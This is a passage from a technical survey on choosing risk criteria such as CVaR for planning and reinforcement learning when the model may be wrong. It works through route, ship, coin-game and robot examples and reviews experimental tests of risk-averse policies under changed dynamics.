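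A single criterion is simpler to specify, however, because it needs only one nominal model and one level. The alternative needs a probability for every candidate and a setting for each layer, and those probabilities can matter a great deal in the tail. If the planner had originally given the slip probability of 0.25 a weight of 0.05 and moved the rest to 0.10, the initial value of B would have been 13.4 instead of 15.45, yet few planners could justify choosing one of those weights over the other.

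A single criterion is also easier to compute, and the methods that make separate measures tractable tend to lose part of the separation. The entropic method of Hau and colleagues links the two attitudes and does not account for the spread of the models. Worst-case planning does not use the models' probabilities. Nested measures treat a fixed error as if it could change at every step. A planner with a few candidate models and a short task can avoid these compromises by evaluating each policy under each model, but some compromise is hard to avoid in larger problems.

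At a single step the two approaches are compatible, because coherent measures in the two layers combine into one coherent measure of the cost. The planner can therefore derive its envelope from separate judgements about noise and doubt. With CVaR at level 0.2 across the four models and level 0.8 within each, the envelope for route B allows a slip probability of up to 0.219. After the 20 clean trips, the limit falls to 0.083. That limit still includes a factor of 1.25 for noise, so this planner values B at 10.5 and keeps the robot on A.

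## Choosing the size and shape of the criterion

A risk criterion has a size, such as the level α of CVaR, and a shape, which determines how its allowance for error varies across outcomes. To guard against model error, both need to reflect how wrong the model may be. The main ways to choose them use the data used to build the model, trials with other data, or the choices people make.

### Confidence limits

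In the two-route example, route A costs 10 and route B costs 6, or 60 if the robot slips. Suppose the nominal slip probability of 0.05 comes from 10 slips in 200 trips. If the true probability were 0.083, 10 or fewer slips would occur in 5% of such records, so 0.083 is the one-sided 95% upper limit. This limit is 1.67 times the nominal probability, and the reciprocal of that ratio gives a CVaR level of 0.60. At that level, the value of B is 10.5, which is higher than A's cost of 10, so the planner chooses A.

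The routes tie at level 0.675, which corresponds to a confidence of 88%. A planner content with 85% would therefore take B, and the data can't settle which degree of confidence is right. The result also depends on what the planner assumes about the record:

| Basis for the limit | Highest slip probability | CVaR level | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 slips in 200 trips, 95% confidence | 0.083 | 0.60 | 10.5 |
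| 100 slips in 2,000 trips, 95% confidence | 0.059 | 0.85 | 9.2 |
| 10 slips in 200 trips, one of 100 estimates that must all hold | 0.12 | 0.41 | 12.6 |
| All 10 slips on one of 20 days | 0.22 | 0.23 | 17.7 |

A model with many estimated probabilities needs stricter limits, because about five in a hundred 95% limits will be too low. If each limit is set at 99.95%, the chance that any of the hundred is too low stays below 5%. The last row shows the effect of dependence between trips. If the robot made ten trips a day and slipped on every trip of one icy day, the record amounts to one bad day in twenty, which is much weaker evidence than ten slips in 200 independent trips.

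A single CVaR level also fits only one outcome well. An outcome seen once in 200 trips has an upper limit 4.7 times its estimate, while one seen 100 times has a limit only 1.12 times its estimate. CVaR applies the same ratio to both. Separate limits for each outcome avoid this, but they still cover only sampling error. If someone has resurfaced the road since the trips, the true slip probability may be far outside these limits.

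### Detection error probabilities

Economists often set the exponential criterion's θ differently, using a method that Anderson, Hansen and Sargent proposed in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection* (2003). The planner solves the problem for some θ and finds the worst-case model. The planner then simulates many records from the nominal model and many from the worst-case model, each as long as the real record, and attributes each one to whichever model makes it more likely. The detection error probability is the average of the two error rates. It is 0.5 if the models are indistinguishable and near zero if they are easy to tell apart from the data. The planner raises θ until this probability falls to a chosen cut-off, often 10% or 20%.

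For route B, θ = 0.01 gives a worst-case slip probability of 0.083. With 200 trips, the best test is to attribute a record to the nominal model if it has 13 slips or fewer. This is wrong 13% of the time when the nominal model is true and 22% of the time when the worst-case model is true, so the detection error probability is about 17%. With a cut-off of 10%, θ can rise to about 0.013. At that θ, route B has a value of 9.8 and the planner takes it.

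The confidence limit led to A even though it allowed a slip probability of only 0.083, which is lower than the 0.096 in the worst-case model at θ = 0.013. The difference comes from the penalty that the exponential criterion subtracts. Two careful planners with data from the same 200 trips can therefore disagree if they prefer different kinds of criterion.

The method can also show that a criterion guards against the wrong thing. At θ = 0.2, the ship's worst-case b of 1.35 may be plausible, but the noise variance of 4.06 is much harder to believe. The detection error probability is below 0.2% with a log of only fifty steps. A strict planner would have to reduce θ until the noise variance became believable, and would then lose protection against an error in b.

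### Validation on other data

A more direct approach is to compute a policy for each of several settings using part of the data, measure each policy's costs on the rest, and keep the best. This needs enough data for the costly outcomes to appear in the held-out part. If the planner holds out 40 of the 200 trips, route A looks better whenever those 40 include three or more slips. This happens 32% of the time even if the true slip probability is 0.05 and B is the better route.

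Gotoh, Kim and Lim show in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2021) that a small amount of robustness barely changes the mean result on new data but noticeably reduces the variance. The ordinary solution already minimises the mean, so a small step away from it has only a second-order effect on the mean. It does not minimise the variance, which can change in proportion to the step. A planner who selects the setting with the best mean will therefore often choose too little robustness. They recommend estimating the mean and variance for each setting by resampling the data, and choosing a setting based on the trade-off between the two. They also found that a fixed confidence level, such as 90%, can be very conservative.

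Their work concerns single decisions based on a sample, but the ship shows a similar pattern:

| θ | Average cost per step, b = 1 | Variance of total cost, per step, b = 1 | Average cost per step, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 | 7.02 | 6.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.625 | 6.60 | 4.73 |
| 0.1 | 1.650 | 6.34 | 3.82 |
| 0.2 | 1.806 | 6.70 | 2.87 |

Setting θ = 0.05 raises the average cost by 0.4% and cuts the variance by 6%, which looks worthwhile. A planner who saw only the two columns for b = 1 would reject θ = 0.2, because θ = 0.1 has a lower average cost and a lower variance. But if b is actually 1.5, θ = 0.2 is the best of the four settings. Data from the nominal system can show how well a setting controls noise, but not how it would perform in a different system.

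Coache and Jaimungal (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures*, suggest adding a test environment that differs from the training environment. The tolerance for error should be just large enough that the policy does fairly well in the test environment while staying close to the best policy for the training environment. They hope the resulting policy will also hold up in untested environments. This is sensible, but the chosen tolerance depends on which test environment the designer picks. If the designer of the ship's controller tests b = 0.5, for instance, the best θ is zero.

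### One level for noise and model error

These procedures set an allowance for model error. For a single decision, a planner who also dislikes noise can account for both by multiplying the two CVaR levels, as with the two levels of 0.8 on route B. In general, if the alternative models' probabilities are at most κ times the nominal ones, the worst CVaR at level α over those models equals the nominal model's CVaR at level α/κ.

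The two factors multiply, so no probability can exceed κ/α times its nominal value p. Conversely, every distribution q within that limit can be reached. This requires a single model p̃ that, for every outcome, is at most κp, so that the planner considers it possible, and at least αq, so that CVaR at level α can turn it into q. Such a model exists because the lower bounds αq never exceed the upper bounds κp, the lower bounds sum to α ≤ 1, and the upper bounds sum to κ ≥ 1. We can therefore start from αq and raise the probabilities within their bounds until they sum to 1.

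With 10 slips in 200 trips, κ is 1.67. If the noise level α is 0.8, the combined level is 0.48, and the value of B rises from 10.5 to 11.6. With 2,000 trips and the same proportion of slips, κ falls to 1.18 and the combined level rises to 0.68, just high enough for the planner to take B. α stays at 0.8 while κ changes, so the planner needs to record them separately.

Ni and Lai (2024) state the rule for sequential problems in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*. If both limits apply to each transition, the rule holds for nested CVaR, and level α becomes level α/κ. If both apply to whole trajectories, it holds for static CVaR. But Ni and Lai limit the model's error at each transition and then apply the rule to the CVaR of the total cost, which can give too small a value.

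Dividing α by κ once does not allow for a model error that recurs at every step. An example is the robot that takes ten steps with a nominal slip probability of 0.05. With κ = 2 and α = 0.2, the worst model has a slip probability of 0.1 at every step, and the static CVaR at level 0.2 under that model is 2.42 slips. The rule instead uses the CVaR at level 0.1 under the nominal model, which is only 1.99 slips. Over 100 steps, the two values are about 14 and 9 slips.

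Their version for KL divergence is also unreliable. It replaces the robust CVaR with EVaR at level α/κ^(1/α) when the true model lies within a KL divergence of log κ from the nominal one. When κ = 1 there is no model error, so the result should be plain CVaR, which is 19.5 for route B at α = 0.2, but the formula gives 45.3. The formula can also be too low. If log κ is 0.14, the slip probability may be as high as 0.2. CVaR at level 0.2 then makes a slip certain and gives 60, while the formula gives about 54. It is safer to find the highest slip probability within the KL limit and then apply CVaR to it.

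### When the error depends on the action

The α/κ rule assumes that κ is the same for every action. Suppose the robot can drive route B slowly, which adds 1 to the cost whether or not it slips. All the data come from slow trips, and the engineer assumes a slip probability of 0.05 at either speed. The true probability could be up to 1.2 times that at low speed and up to three times that at high speed. The worst-case expected cost is 10.2 for driving slowly and 14.1 for driving fast.

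No single CVaR level can make the planner slow down. Under the nominal model, driving slowly has the same cost distribution as driving fast, shifted up by 1, so by translation invariance its CVaR is exactly 1 higher at every level. Errors of this kind are likely to be common, since data usually come from an existing way of operating and the planner is looking for a better one.

Ni and Lai address this with NCVaR, a coherent measure in which the limit on each transition's ratio is κ(x, a)/α. The measure has the right shape for the problem, but their algorithm for minimising it adds the current risk level to the state, as Chow and colleagues did. If κ is 1 everywhere, this is the problem Chow and colleagues tried to solve, so the counterexample by Hau and colleagues also applies. A planner who applies the separate limits at each step, with no further budget for the trajectory, can use an ordinary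 robust MDP instead.

### Fitting a risk function to data

Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name "risk-shaping" to a procedure that learns a criterion's shape. They define the risk in state x as

R(x) = E[f(B − J(x))],

where B is the total reward from that state, J(x) is its expected value, and f is a function to be learned. The inputs are simulated rewards and a separate measure of how dangerous each state is. The output is the f that best matches the two.

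Di Castro and colleagues use the example of a gambler who wins or loses one dollar per bet with equal probability and must stop when the money runs out. They define the danger of a state as the probability of ruin within the next k bets. With k = 10, a gambler with $1 has a 75% chance of ruin, while a gambler with $11 can't be ruined in that time. But the variance of the poorer gambler's fortune after ten bets is 4.2, compared with 10 for the richer gambler, because the poorer gambler usually has to stop early. Penalising variance would therefore treat the safe gambler as riskier. To match the ruin probabilities, they fitted a bell-shaped curve, f(y) = 1/(1 + b(y − c)²), which isn't convex. They conclude that a useful risk function need not be coherent.

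The example is a good argument against using variance but a weaker one against coherent measures. The function f depends only on the deviation from the expected reward, so the amount of money the gambler started with doesn't affect it. Applying CVaR to final wealth instead would rank these two gamblers correctly, since the first may end with nothing and the second can't end with less than $1.

The fitted function also contains no information about model error. Di Castro and colleagues calculated the ruin probabilities from a known model with fair bets. If the chance of losing each bet is actually 55%, a gambler with $3 has a 0.166 chance of ruin within three bets instead of 0.125, and the fitting procedure would not reveal the difference. The fitted function cannot be interpreted as a worst case over models either, because every such worst case is convex in the cost and the fitted function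 is not. The procedure is useful when someone can measure the danger reliably but needs a convenient function of the reward to train on.

Di Castro and colleagues trained agents to cross a grid containing mines, with a limit on one of three risk functions. In some cases, a one-sided square root, which is not coherent, prevented violations of the limit best, but severe functions of this kind could also stop the agent from reaching its target. The researchers chose the functions by hand, so the experiments do not test whether a fitted shape performs better.

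### Inferring a criterion from people's choices

Majumdar and Pavone recommend six axioms for the risk measures robots use. Only weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels satisfy all six. To choose among these measures, they suggest that a designer learn the weights from how people judge risk in the same task.

In the route example, if a traveller takes A when its cost is 10, the worst slip probability in the traveller's envelope must be at least 0.074. If the same traveller switches to B when the cost of A rises to 12, that probability must be at most 0.111. If the traveller uses CVaR, the CVaR level must therefore be between 0.45 and 0.675, and further choices would narrow the range.

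Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. For a single decision with known costs, each observed choice gives a linear inequality that every model in the person's envelope must satisfy. The algorithm starts with all possible distributions and removes those that violate an inequality. The remaining set contains the true envelope, provided that the person minimises a coherent risk measure. For longer tasks, they fit the envelope and the cost function together by maximum likelihood.

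Singh and colleagues tested their method for longer tasks on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car held its speed, accelerated or slowed, with probability 0.3 each, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The researchers described the manoeuvres to the drivers but not their probabilities. After one minute of data, the fitted model predicted the following distance of one very cautious driver about 22% better than a model that assumed the driver was indifferent to risk. For a driver who followed closely, the two models did equally well.

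In the envelope fitted to the cautious driver, the probability that the leading car slows ranges from about 0.5 to 0.85. The true probability, 0.3, is outside that range, so the envelope offers no general guarantee against model error. It would underestimate the expected cost of any event that happens when the leading car does not slow. Singh and colleagues attribute some of the model's mistakes to overfitting and suggest collecting more data, but even a perfect fit would describe only the driver. The driver's caution could reflect fear of a crash, a mistaken belief about the leading car, or doubt about its behaviour, and a designer would want to copy only some of these.

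Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, let the learner design the situations in which a person chooses. They assume that a finite list of candidates includes the person's true cost function and risk measure, plus a discount factor in longer problems. They prove that, under technical conditions, any two candidates lead to different choices in some situation, so enough random questions will identify the right one. In simulations, questions designed to separate the candidates did this much faster than random ones. They describe identifying a coherent risk measure from behaviour as largely unresolved outside such restricted settings.

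The questions in this method state the probabilities, so the answers reflect the person's attitude to noise and not any doubt about the probabilities. This makes the method a reasonable way to choose α in the α/κ rule, since α is meant to express that attitude. The value of κ has to come from evidence about the model, such as the 200 trips. If the designer inferred a level from the behaviour of someone who already doubted the probabilities, it would combine their attitude to noise with their doubt, and dividing it by κ would count the doubt twice.

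### A criterion computed from the model it distrusts

Every risk measure of this kind needs a nominal distribution and usually depends on the part of it that the data support least. With 200 trips, the estimated slip probability has a standard error of 0.015, which gives the expected cost of B a standard error of 0.83. The standard error of CVaR at level 0.2 is 4.2, because CVaR at that level multiplies any error in the slip probability by five.

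The margin also shrinks when the estimate is too low. Suppose the true slip probability is 0.05 but the robot happens to slip only five times in 200 trips. The estimate is then 0.025, and CVaR at level 0.60 allows for a probability of only 0.042. Recomputing the 95% limit gives 0.052, which requires level 0.48. A level carried over from another data set can therefore fail to cover the true probability when the new estimate is low by chance.

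A model can be accurate enough for ordinary planning but useless for a cautious planner. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) studies learned models that give the exact expected total reward of every policy. Planning for expected reward with such a model finds a policy that is optimal in the true system. In the paper's example, one action always gives zero, and the other gives a total reward uniform between −2 and 2. A model in which both actions always give zero has no error in any expected value, but the CVaR at level 0.2 of the second action's cost is zero in the model and 1.6 in the true system.

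They prove that the only risk measures safe to use with every such model are increasing functions of the expected reward. They also show that the possible loss grows with risk aversion. If no single cost exceeds 1 in size and the discount factor is 0.9, there is a problem in which a planner who uses CVaR at level 0.2 loses at least 8, whatever the starting state. At level 0.675, the corresponding loss is at least 3.25. These are constructed examples, so typical losses may be much smaller.

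Kastner and colleagues prove that a model with the right distribution of total rewards for every policy would be enough for any law-invariant risk measure, but such a model is impractical to learn. They instead match selected statistics, such as the mean and variance, which is enough for risk measures that depend only on those statistics. A designer who follows this method must have some idea of the criterion before fitting the model, which is awkward if the criterion is meant to compensate for the model's faults.

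### How much small errors matter

However, small errors need not cause large losses. In *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems*, Shao, Gupta and Haskell (2022) study a planner who applies a coherent risk measure at every step. They prove that the optimal value varies continuously with the model if the costs, transition probabilities, available actions and discount factor do, and if the risk envelope changes continuously with the state and the model. The result also covers changes in the risk measure itself, so under these conditions a slightly wrong estimate of the planner's preferences changes the value only slightly.

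The condition on transition probabilities is strict because it requires the probability of every event to change gradually. Theorems for expected cost usually require this only of the averages of continuous functions. If a model places an obstacle at an exact point and the obstacle is really a centimetre away, the probability that it is at the modelled point drops from 1 to 0. The shift therefore does not count as a small error under this theorem. Adding some spread to the obstacle's modelled position would solve the problem.

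Shao and colleagues also bound the size of the change. Suppose the available actions are fixed and the immediate cost changes by at most L_c for each unit of change in the state, action or parameter. Let L_ρ limit how fast the set of reweighted next-state distributions moves, measured by Wasserstein distance. Over an infinite horizon, the optimal value then changes by at most

L_c / (1 − γ(1 + L_ρ))

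per unit. With γ = 0.9 and L_c = 1, this is 10 when L_ρ is zero, 18 when it is 0.05 and 100 when it is 0.1. There is no bound once L_ρ reaches 0.11. Many ordinary systems are beyond that point. If the ship starts one metre further from its track and the steering is the same, it will be one metre further away at the next step too, so L_ρ is at least 1. The theorem can reassure a planner whose system forgets its state quickly, but it gives no size for the error and no rule for choosing the level.

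Coache and Jaimungal build an allowance for model error into the risk measure. At each step they take the worst case over all distributions of the remaining cost within Wasserstein distance ε of the nominal one. The risk measure is a weighted average of the quantiles of that cost, with weights w(u). If the weights never decrease as the cost rises, the measure is coherent and the worst case has a simple form. Changing the distribution adds a function h(u) to the quantiles, with ∫h² ≤ ε², so by Cauchy–Schwarz the risk rises by at most ε√(∫w²). An h proportional to w attains this bound. For CVaR at level α, the increase is ε/√α.

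The increase is the same for every action. With ε = 1 and α = 0.2, it adds 2.24 to the values of both routes, so the planner's choice doesn't change. As Coache and Jaimungal point out, a constant tolerance therefore has no effect on the optimal policy. The criterion now allows for error even in a seemingly certain cost, but by the same amount everywhere. To affect decisions, the tolerance must be larger where the model is less reliable.

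They mainly pursue another remedy, requiring every alternative distribution to have the same mean and variance as the nominal one. In a portfolio problem with eight stocks and twelve trading periods, they trained agents on nested CVaR at levels 0.9 and 0.8. As the tolerance rose, the agents moved towards equal investment in all eight stocks, which looks sensibly cautious. But the restriction on mean and variance rules out any error in the expected cost still to come, so it excludes a slip probability of 0.083 on route B.

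Adding restrictions to the ambiguity set can also bring back non-monotonicity, a fault that coherent measures avoid. Once ε is large enough, the worst-case CVaR at level α is the mean plus √(1/α − 1) times the standard deviation. The two controllers from earlier each have four equally likely costs, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the first and 2, 2, 3 and 4 for the second. With α = 0.2 and ε of about 0.91 or more, their worst-case CVaRs are 4.74 and 4.41, so the planner picks the second controller even though it never costs less than the first. The robust version of a coherent measure is not automatically coherent, so a designer who restricts the ambiguity set should check monotonicity again.

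### What a complete procedure would still need

None of these methods covers every step from doubts about a model to a finished criterion. A complete procedure would have to start with a list of possible errors, including outcomes that the model omits, because the usual measures can't cover those at any level. For each uncertain quantity, the planner would need to say which states and actions it affects, whether the error persists, and whether the error can depend on the policy. For example, the slip probability on route B might have a statistical limit of 0.083 for the conditions in the record and a higher limit for winter, based on an engineer's judgement.

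The planner should determine their attitude to noise separately, by answering questions with known probabilities. They could then combine that attitude with the list of errors and check whether any standard risk measure gives the right allowances. For one route and one slip probability, CVaR at level α/κ does. For a ship with an uncertain b, the planner should probably keep the range of b explicit and evaluate each controller across it. A planner who uses a standard measure anyway should at least calculate its worst-case model and ask whether an engineer would believe it.

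The procedure also needs a rule for updating. New trips should change κ, a repaired road should change the nominal model, and neither should change α. The planner also has to test the chosen policy under errors that were not used to choose it, since a criterion tuned to one test environment may work only there. In large problems, computing the true worst case may be intractable when errors are linked across states. The planner would then need to know how much protection an approximate solution loses, which the theorems on continuity and equivalence do not establish.

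## Tests of risk-averse policies under changed dynamics

To measure how much protection a risk criterion gives, researchers train a risk-averse policy under one set of dynamics, run it under another, and compare it with a policy trained to do well on average. Most of these tests use simulated robots, whose mass or friction is easy to change. The tests usually report rewards, so higher scores are better here, and CVaR averages the lowest scores.

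*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which bases its training method on the dual form of CVaR, describes the link between CVaR and robustness to modelling errors as well established. The mathematics supports this, but the experiments are harder to interpret. Many risk-averse methods train on several versions of a simulator, and that variety alone may make a policy robust. Researchers can credit the risk criterion only if they also train a policy for average reward on the same versions. It also matters whether the risk measure covers noise within one model, differences between models, or both.

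### Aversion to noise in a single model

A betting game used by Han and colleagues shows how aversion to noise can help when the model is wrong. Ten coins each land heads with probability 0.6. The player sees the number of heads and either bets a dollar that the next toss of all ten will show more heads, bets that it will show fewer, or sits out. A tie loses. The player with the highest expected winnings bets on more heads after 5 or fewer, bets on fewer after 7 or more, and sits out only after 6. A player who uses CVaR at level 0.5 also sits out after 5 and 7. If both keep these rules when the true probability is different, their average winnings per round are:

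| True probability of heads | Expected-value player | CVaR player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 (the model) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | −0.14 | −0.05 |

Caution reduces winnings by 30% if the model is right, makes little difference if the model's error is small, and helps considerably if the error is large. The CVaR player refuses the bets that are most likely to lose, and an error can easily turn these bets from good to bad. After 5 heads, a bet on more heads wins 63% of the time if the probability of heads is 0.6, but only 17% if it is 0.4.

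Guarding against noise and guarding against model error can require different changes to a policy. In Han and colleagues' stock-control problem, a planner who minimises expected cost restocks to 8 units when 2 or fewer are left. With CVaR at level 0.2, the planner restocks when 5 are left, but still to 8 units. A robust planner who considers other demand distributions within a KL limit also changes the restocking level, from 8 units to 7.

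Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested risk-averse policies on a four-legged robot. They trained every policy on flat ground in a simulator that varied the joint settings and sensor noise within narrow ranges. The baseline policy, trained with a standard method called PPO, maximised average reward. Five others also maximised average reward but had to keep the CVaR of the total reward above a moving target, at CVaR levels from 0.05 to 0.75. The risk measure therefore covered both chance variation in each run and the small differences between simulated robots. Because all the policies trained in the same simulator, the simulator's variation can't explain the differences between them.

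They then tried the policies in eight simulated settings that none had trained in. With delayed motor commands or drifting velocity readings, the policy with level 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's average reward and CVaR. Small levels also did best on rough ground and when something pushed the robot. Level 0.25 did best when the ground friction changed or sensor readings were out of date, and PPO did best on a slope and when the joint gains varied more widely than in training. Results on the real robot, with 15 runs per policy in each setting, were also mixed:

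| | Level 0.05 | Level 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor, average time taken | 18 s | 15 s | 12 s |
| Ramp, success rate | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Turf over hidden cones, success rate | 85% | 60% | 55% |

The most cautious policy took such short steps that it often failed to climb the ramp, while PPO tended to lose its balance. A gap of 25 percentage points represents only about four runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

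No single level was best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit had the robot try level 0.05, level 0.25 and PPO, and increasingly use whichever earned the most reward. Within about two minutes, it settled on PPO on the flat floor and level 0.25 on the ramp. On the turf, level 0.05 stayed upright most often, but the robot stopped using it because it earned less reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that this method doesn't account for the risk of a fall.

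*DiffCVaR* (2026) reports a much larger improvement for a navigation method that uses CVaR in its safety constraints and adjusts how risk-averse it is. With 30 obstacles, more than in training, the method succeeded in 88.2% of runs, against 42.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning. With larger obstacles, the figures were 95.2% and 49.6%. But another controller with CVaR constraints succeeded in only 40.4% and 47.2% of runs in these two tests, so CVaR alone does not explain the gain. The new method's runs also lasted more than twice as long as those of ordinary reinforcement learning. The tests changed the robot's surroundings but not its dynamics.

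### Risk across a collection of models

An early test of risk aversion across models comes from Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward without knowing its exact physical properties. They drew its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia from bell-shaped distributions. The mass, for instance, averaged 6 and ranged from 3 to 9. In each round of training they simulated 240 versions of the robot, one run each, and updated the policy using only the worst fraction of runs. They then tested the policies on a grid of physical properties:

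| Training | Mean score | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average properties | 1,710 | 414 |
| Many simulators, all runs | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Many simulators, worst half | 3,122 | 1,196 |
| Many simulators, worst fifth | 3,097 | 1,833 |
| Many simulators, worst tenth | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Many simulators, worst twentieth | 2,889 | 2,633 |

The mean was highest when training used all the runs, so variety accounts for the whole gain in the mean. Training on only the worst tenth lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile, which is good evidence that a risk criterion can add something that variety does not. The benefit depends heavily on the fraction of runs used, though. Training on the worst half gave no benefit, and training on the worst twentieth was worse on both measures than training on the worst tenth. Training was also unstable if it used a small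 fraction from the start, so the first 100 of the 200 rounds used all the runs.

The objective in *EPOpt* is the CVaR of expected scores across models, but the algorithm ranks individual runs. The worst tenth can therefore include an unlucky run with an easy robot model as well as a typical run with a difficult one, so in practice the criterion also reflects some chance variation between runs of the same model.

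The main test also covers only errors the designers had anticipated. In a separate experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the mass at 6 during training and varied the other three properties. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as well as when the mass had varied in training. They compared this policy only with one trained on a single simulator, so the result shows that the whole method can help with an unanticipated error, but not whether the risk criterion or the variety in training was responsible.

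Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, produced varied transitions from a single simulator. Each time the simulated robot changed state, their algorithm generated five alternative next states by increasing or decreasing each component of the change by up to 20%. It then estimated the action's value using the Wang transform, a coherent risk measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring good ones. At their setting, the worst of the five gets 46% of the weight and the best gets 6%.

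The experiments used five tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated walker run, each with a limit on expected safety violations. The test settings changed the length of the pole, the length of the walker's torso or the density of a four-legged robot's torso after training. The table gives the percentage of policies that stayed within the safety limit across all tasks and test settings. Rewards and violations are relative to those of standard safe reinforcement learning.

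| Training | Within safety limit | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered transitions, average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Altered transitions, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Several simulators, property that changes in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Several simulators, a different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary that sometimes chooses harmful actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

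Replacing standard training with the average over altered transitions raised the safety rate by 23 percentage points, and the risk criterion added 6 more. The criterion's effect ranged from a gain of 16 points when the walker had to walk to a loss of 3 when it had to run. Each task had only five training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The algorithm draws new alterations at every step, so using it without the risk criterion amounts to training on one noisier simulator. Most of the improvement came from that change. The choice of what to vary in training also mattered. Varying the pole's mass helped little when the test changed its length, and the same was true of varying friction when the test changed the torso.

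Han and colleagues tested risk across models in the coin game by training policies with a 0.6 probability of heads, then measuring each policy's worst result over several ranges of true probabilities. Policies trained with CVaR across models had lower costs than those trained with the mean across models. Robust planners with a fixed ambiguity set had an advantage only when the change was about as large as the set allowed for. When the probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, all the methods performed similarly. CVaR across models protects less as training data accumulate, and Han and colleagues suggest that stopping training early might make the policy more robust.

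### One measure for both uncertainties

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) comes closest to the original proposal because it applies one risk measure to noise and model error together. Its algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. The system stays the same between recording and testing, but the learned model may be badly wrong about actions that are rare in the data. A policy trained in that model can exploit the model's errors and then fail in the real system.

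The algorithm fits several neural networks to the data, pools their predictions of the next state, and shifts probability towards the worst predictions at every step. If each network predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_A (noise), and the means vary between networks with standard deviation σ_E (disagreement), the pooled variance is σ_A² + σ_E². The criterion depends only on this total, so it treats noise of 3 and disagreement of 4 the same as noise of 5 and no disagreement.

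Rigter and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. One version kept the networks but maximised average reward, and another kept the risk measure but used a single network. They tested these versions on two noisy tasks, currency exchange and a simulated HIV treatment. The table also includes RAMBO, an explicitly robust method. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, RAMBO trains the model itself to make pessimistic predictions about actions outside the data.

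| | Currency, worst tenth | Currency, average | HIV, worst tenth | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several networks with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| Several networks, average reward | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| One network, with the risk measure | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In the currency task, the criterion doubled the average of the worst tenth of outcomes but lowered the overall average by about a fifth. Using one network instead of several made little difference, so nearly all the benefit came from protection against noise in the exchange rate. In the HIV task, removing either part lowered the scores, but results varied so much between training runs that the size of each effect is uncertain. RAMBO, which doesn't use a risk measure, did about as well as the full method in that task.

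The best evidence of protection against model error comes from simulated robots that move without noise. On one set of hopping data, the full method scored 92.9 on average, compared with 55.3 without the risk measure and 85.0 with one network. On several other data sets, training failed without the risk measure. But on hopping data that included expert performances, the method scored higher without the risk measure (88.6) than with it (81.6).

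Some methods that ignored risk did much better on other tasks. When Rigter and colleagues added strong random forces to a walking robot and included expert performances in the data, their CVaR method scored 10.8 on the worst tenth of runs. TD3+BC, a simple method that seeks a high average reward while staying close to the recorded actions, scored 60.2. They note that methods based on learned models tend to struggle with data from a mixture of behaviours, and that their Gaussian networks cannot represent possible next states that form separate groups.

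Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also learn from fixed data but allow for noise and model error separately. Five neural networks each estimate the distribution of total reward. The algorithm combines these estimates, measures the Wasserstein distance from each one to the combination, and uses the largest distance to set the size of an ambiguity set. It then chooses actions according to the worst value of the risk measure over that set. The allowance for error is therefore larger where the networks disagree, so it can affect decisions, whereas a constant allowance would leave them unchanged.

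In a simulated currency market, the average of the worst half of outcomes was 557 with this method and 454 without the worst-case step. The first figure had a standard deviation of 173 across five training runs, so the gain is uncertain. With the Wang transform, the gain was clearer, from 1,308 to 1,640. Two other changes, which improved how the networks estimate distributions, had a larger effect, raising the average of the worst half from 154 to 454 without the worst-case step.

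In a stock market, where Yoo and Woo expected less uncertainty, the average of the worst half rose only from 30.9 to 31.2, while the overall average fell from 80.5 to 74.8. A simulated drone in random wind reached its goal in 88% of flights with the worst-case step and 82% without it. Yoo and Woo describe no test in which the market or the wind behaved differently from the simulator that supplied the data. Their results therefore support using the method to protect against estimation error, but not against a change in dynamics.

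### A costly hedge

Han and colleagues also used real prices to test policies that hedge an option, which means trading the underlying asset to offset what the seller may have to pay. They updated a distribution over market models before each monthly trade and evaluated the policies on one-year options on two Chinese share indices. The losses were 401 and 190 yuan with CVaR across models, but 96 and 99 yuan with the mean. Losses were larger with a standard hedging formula, at 455 and 253 yuan.

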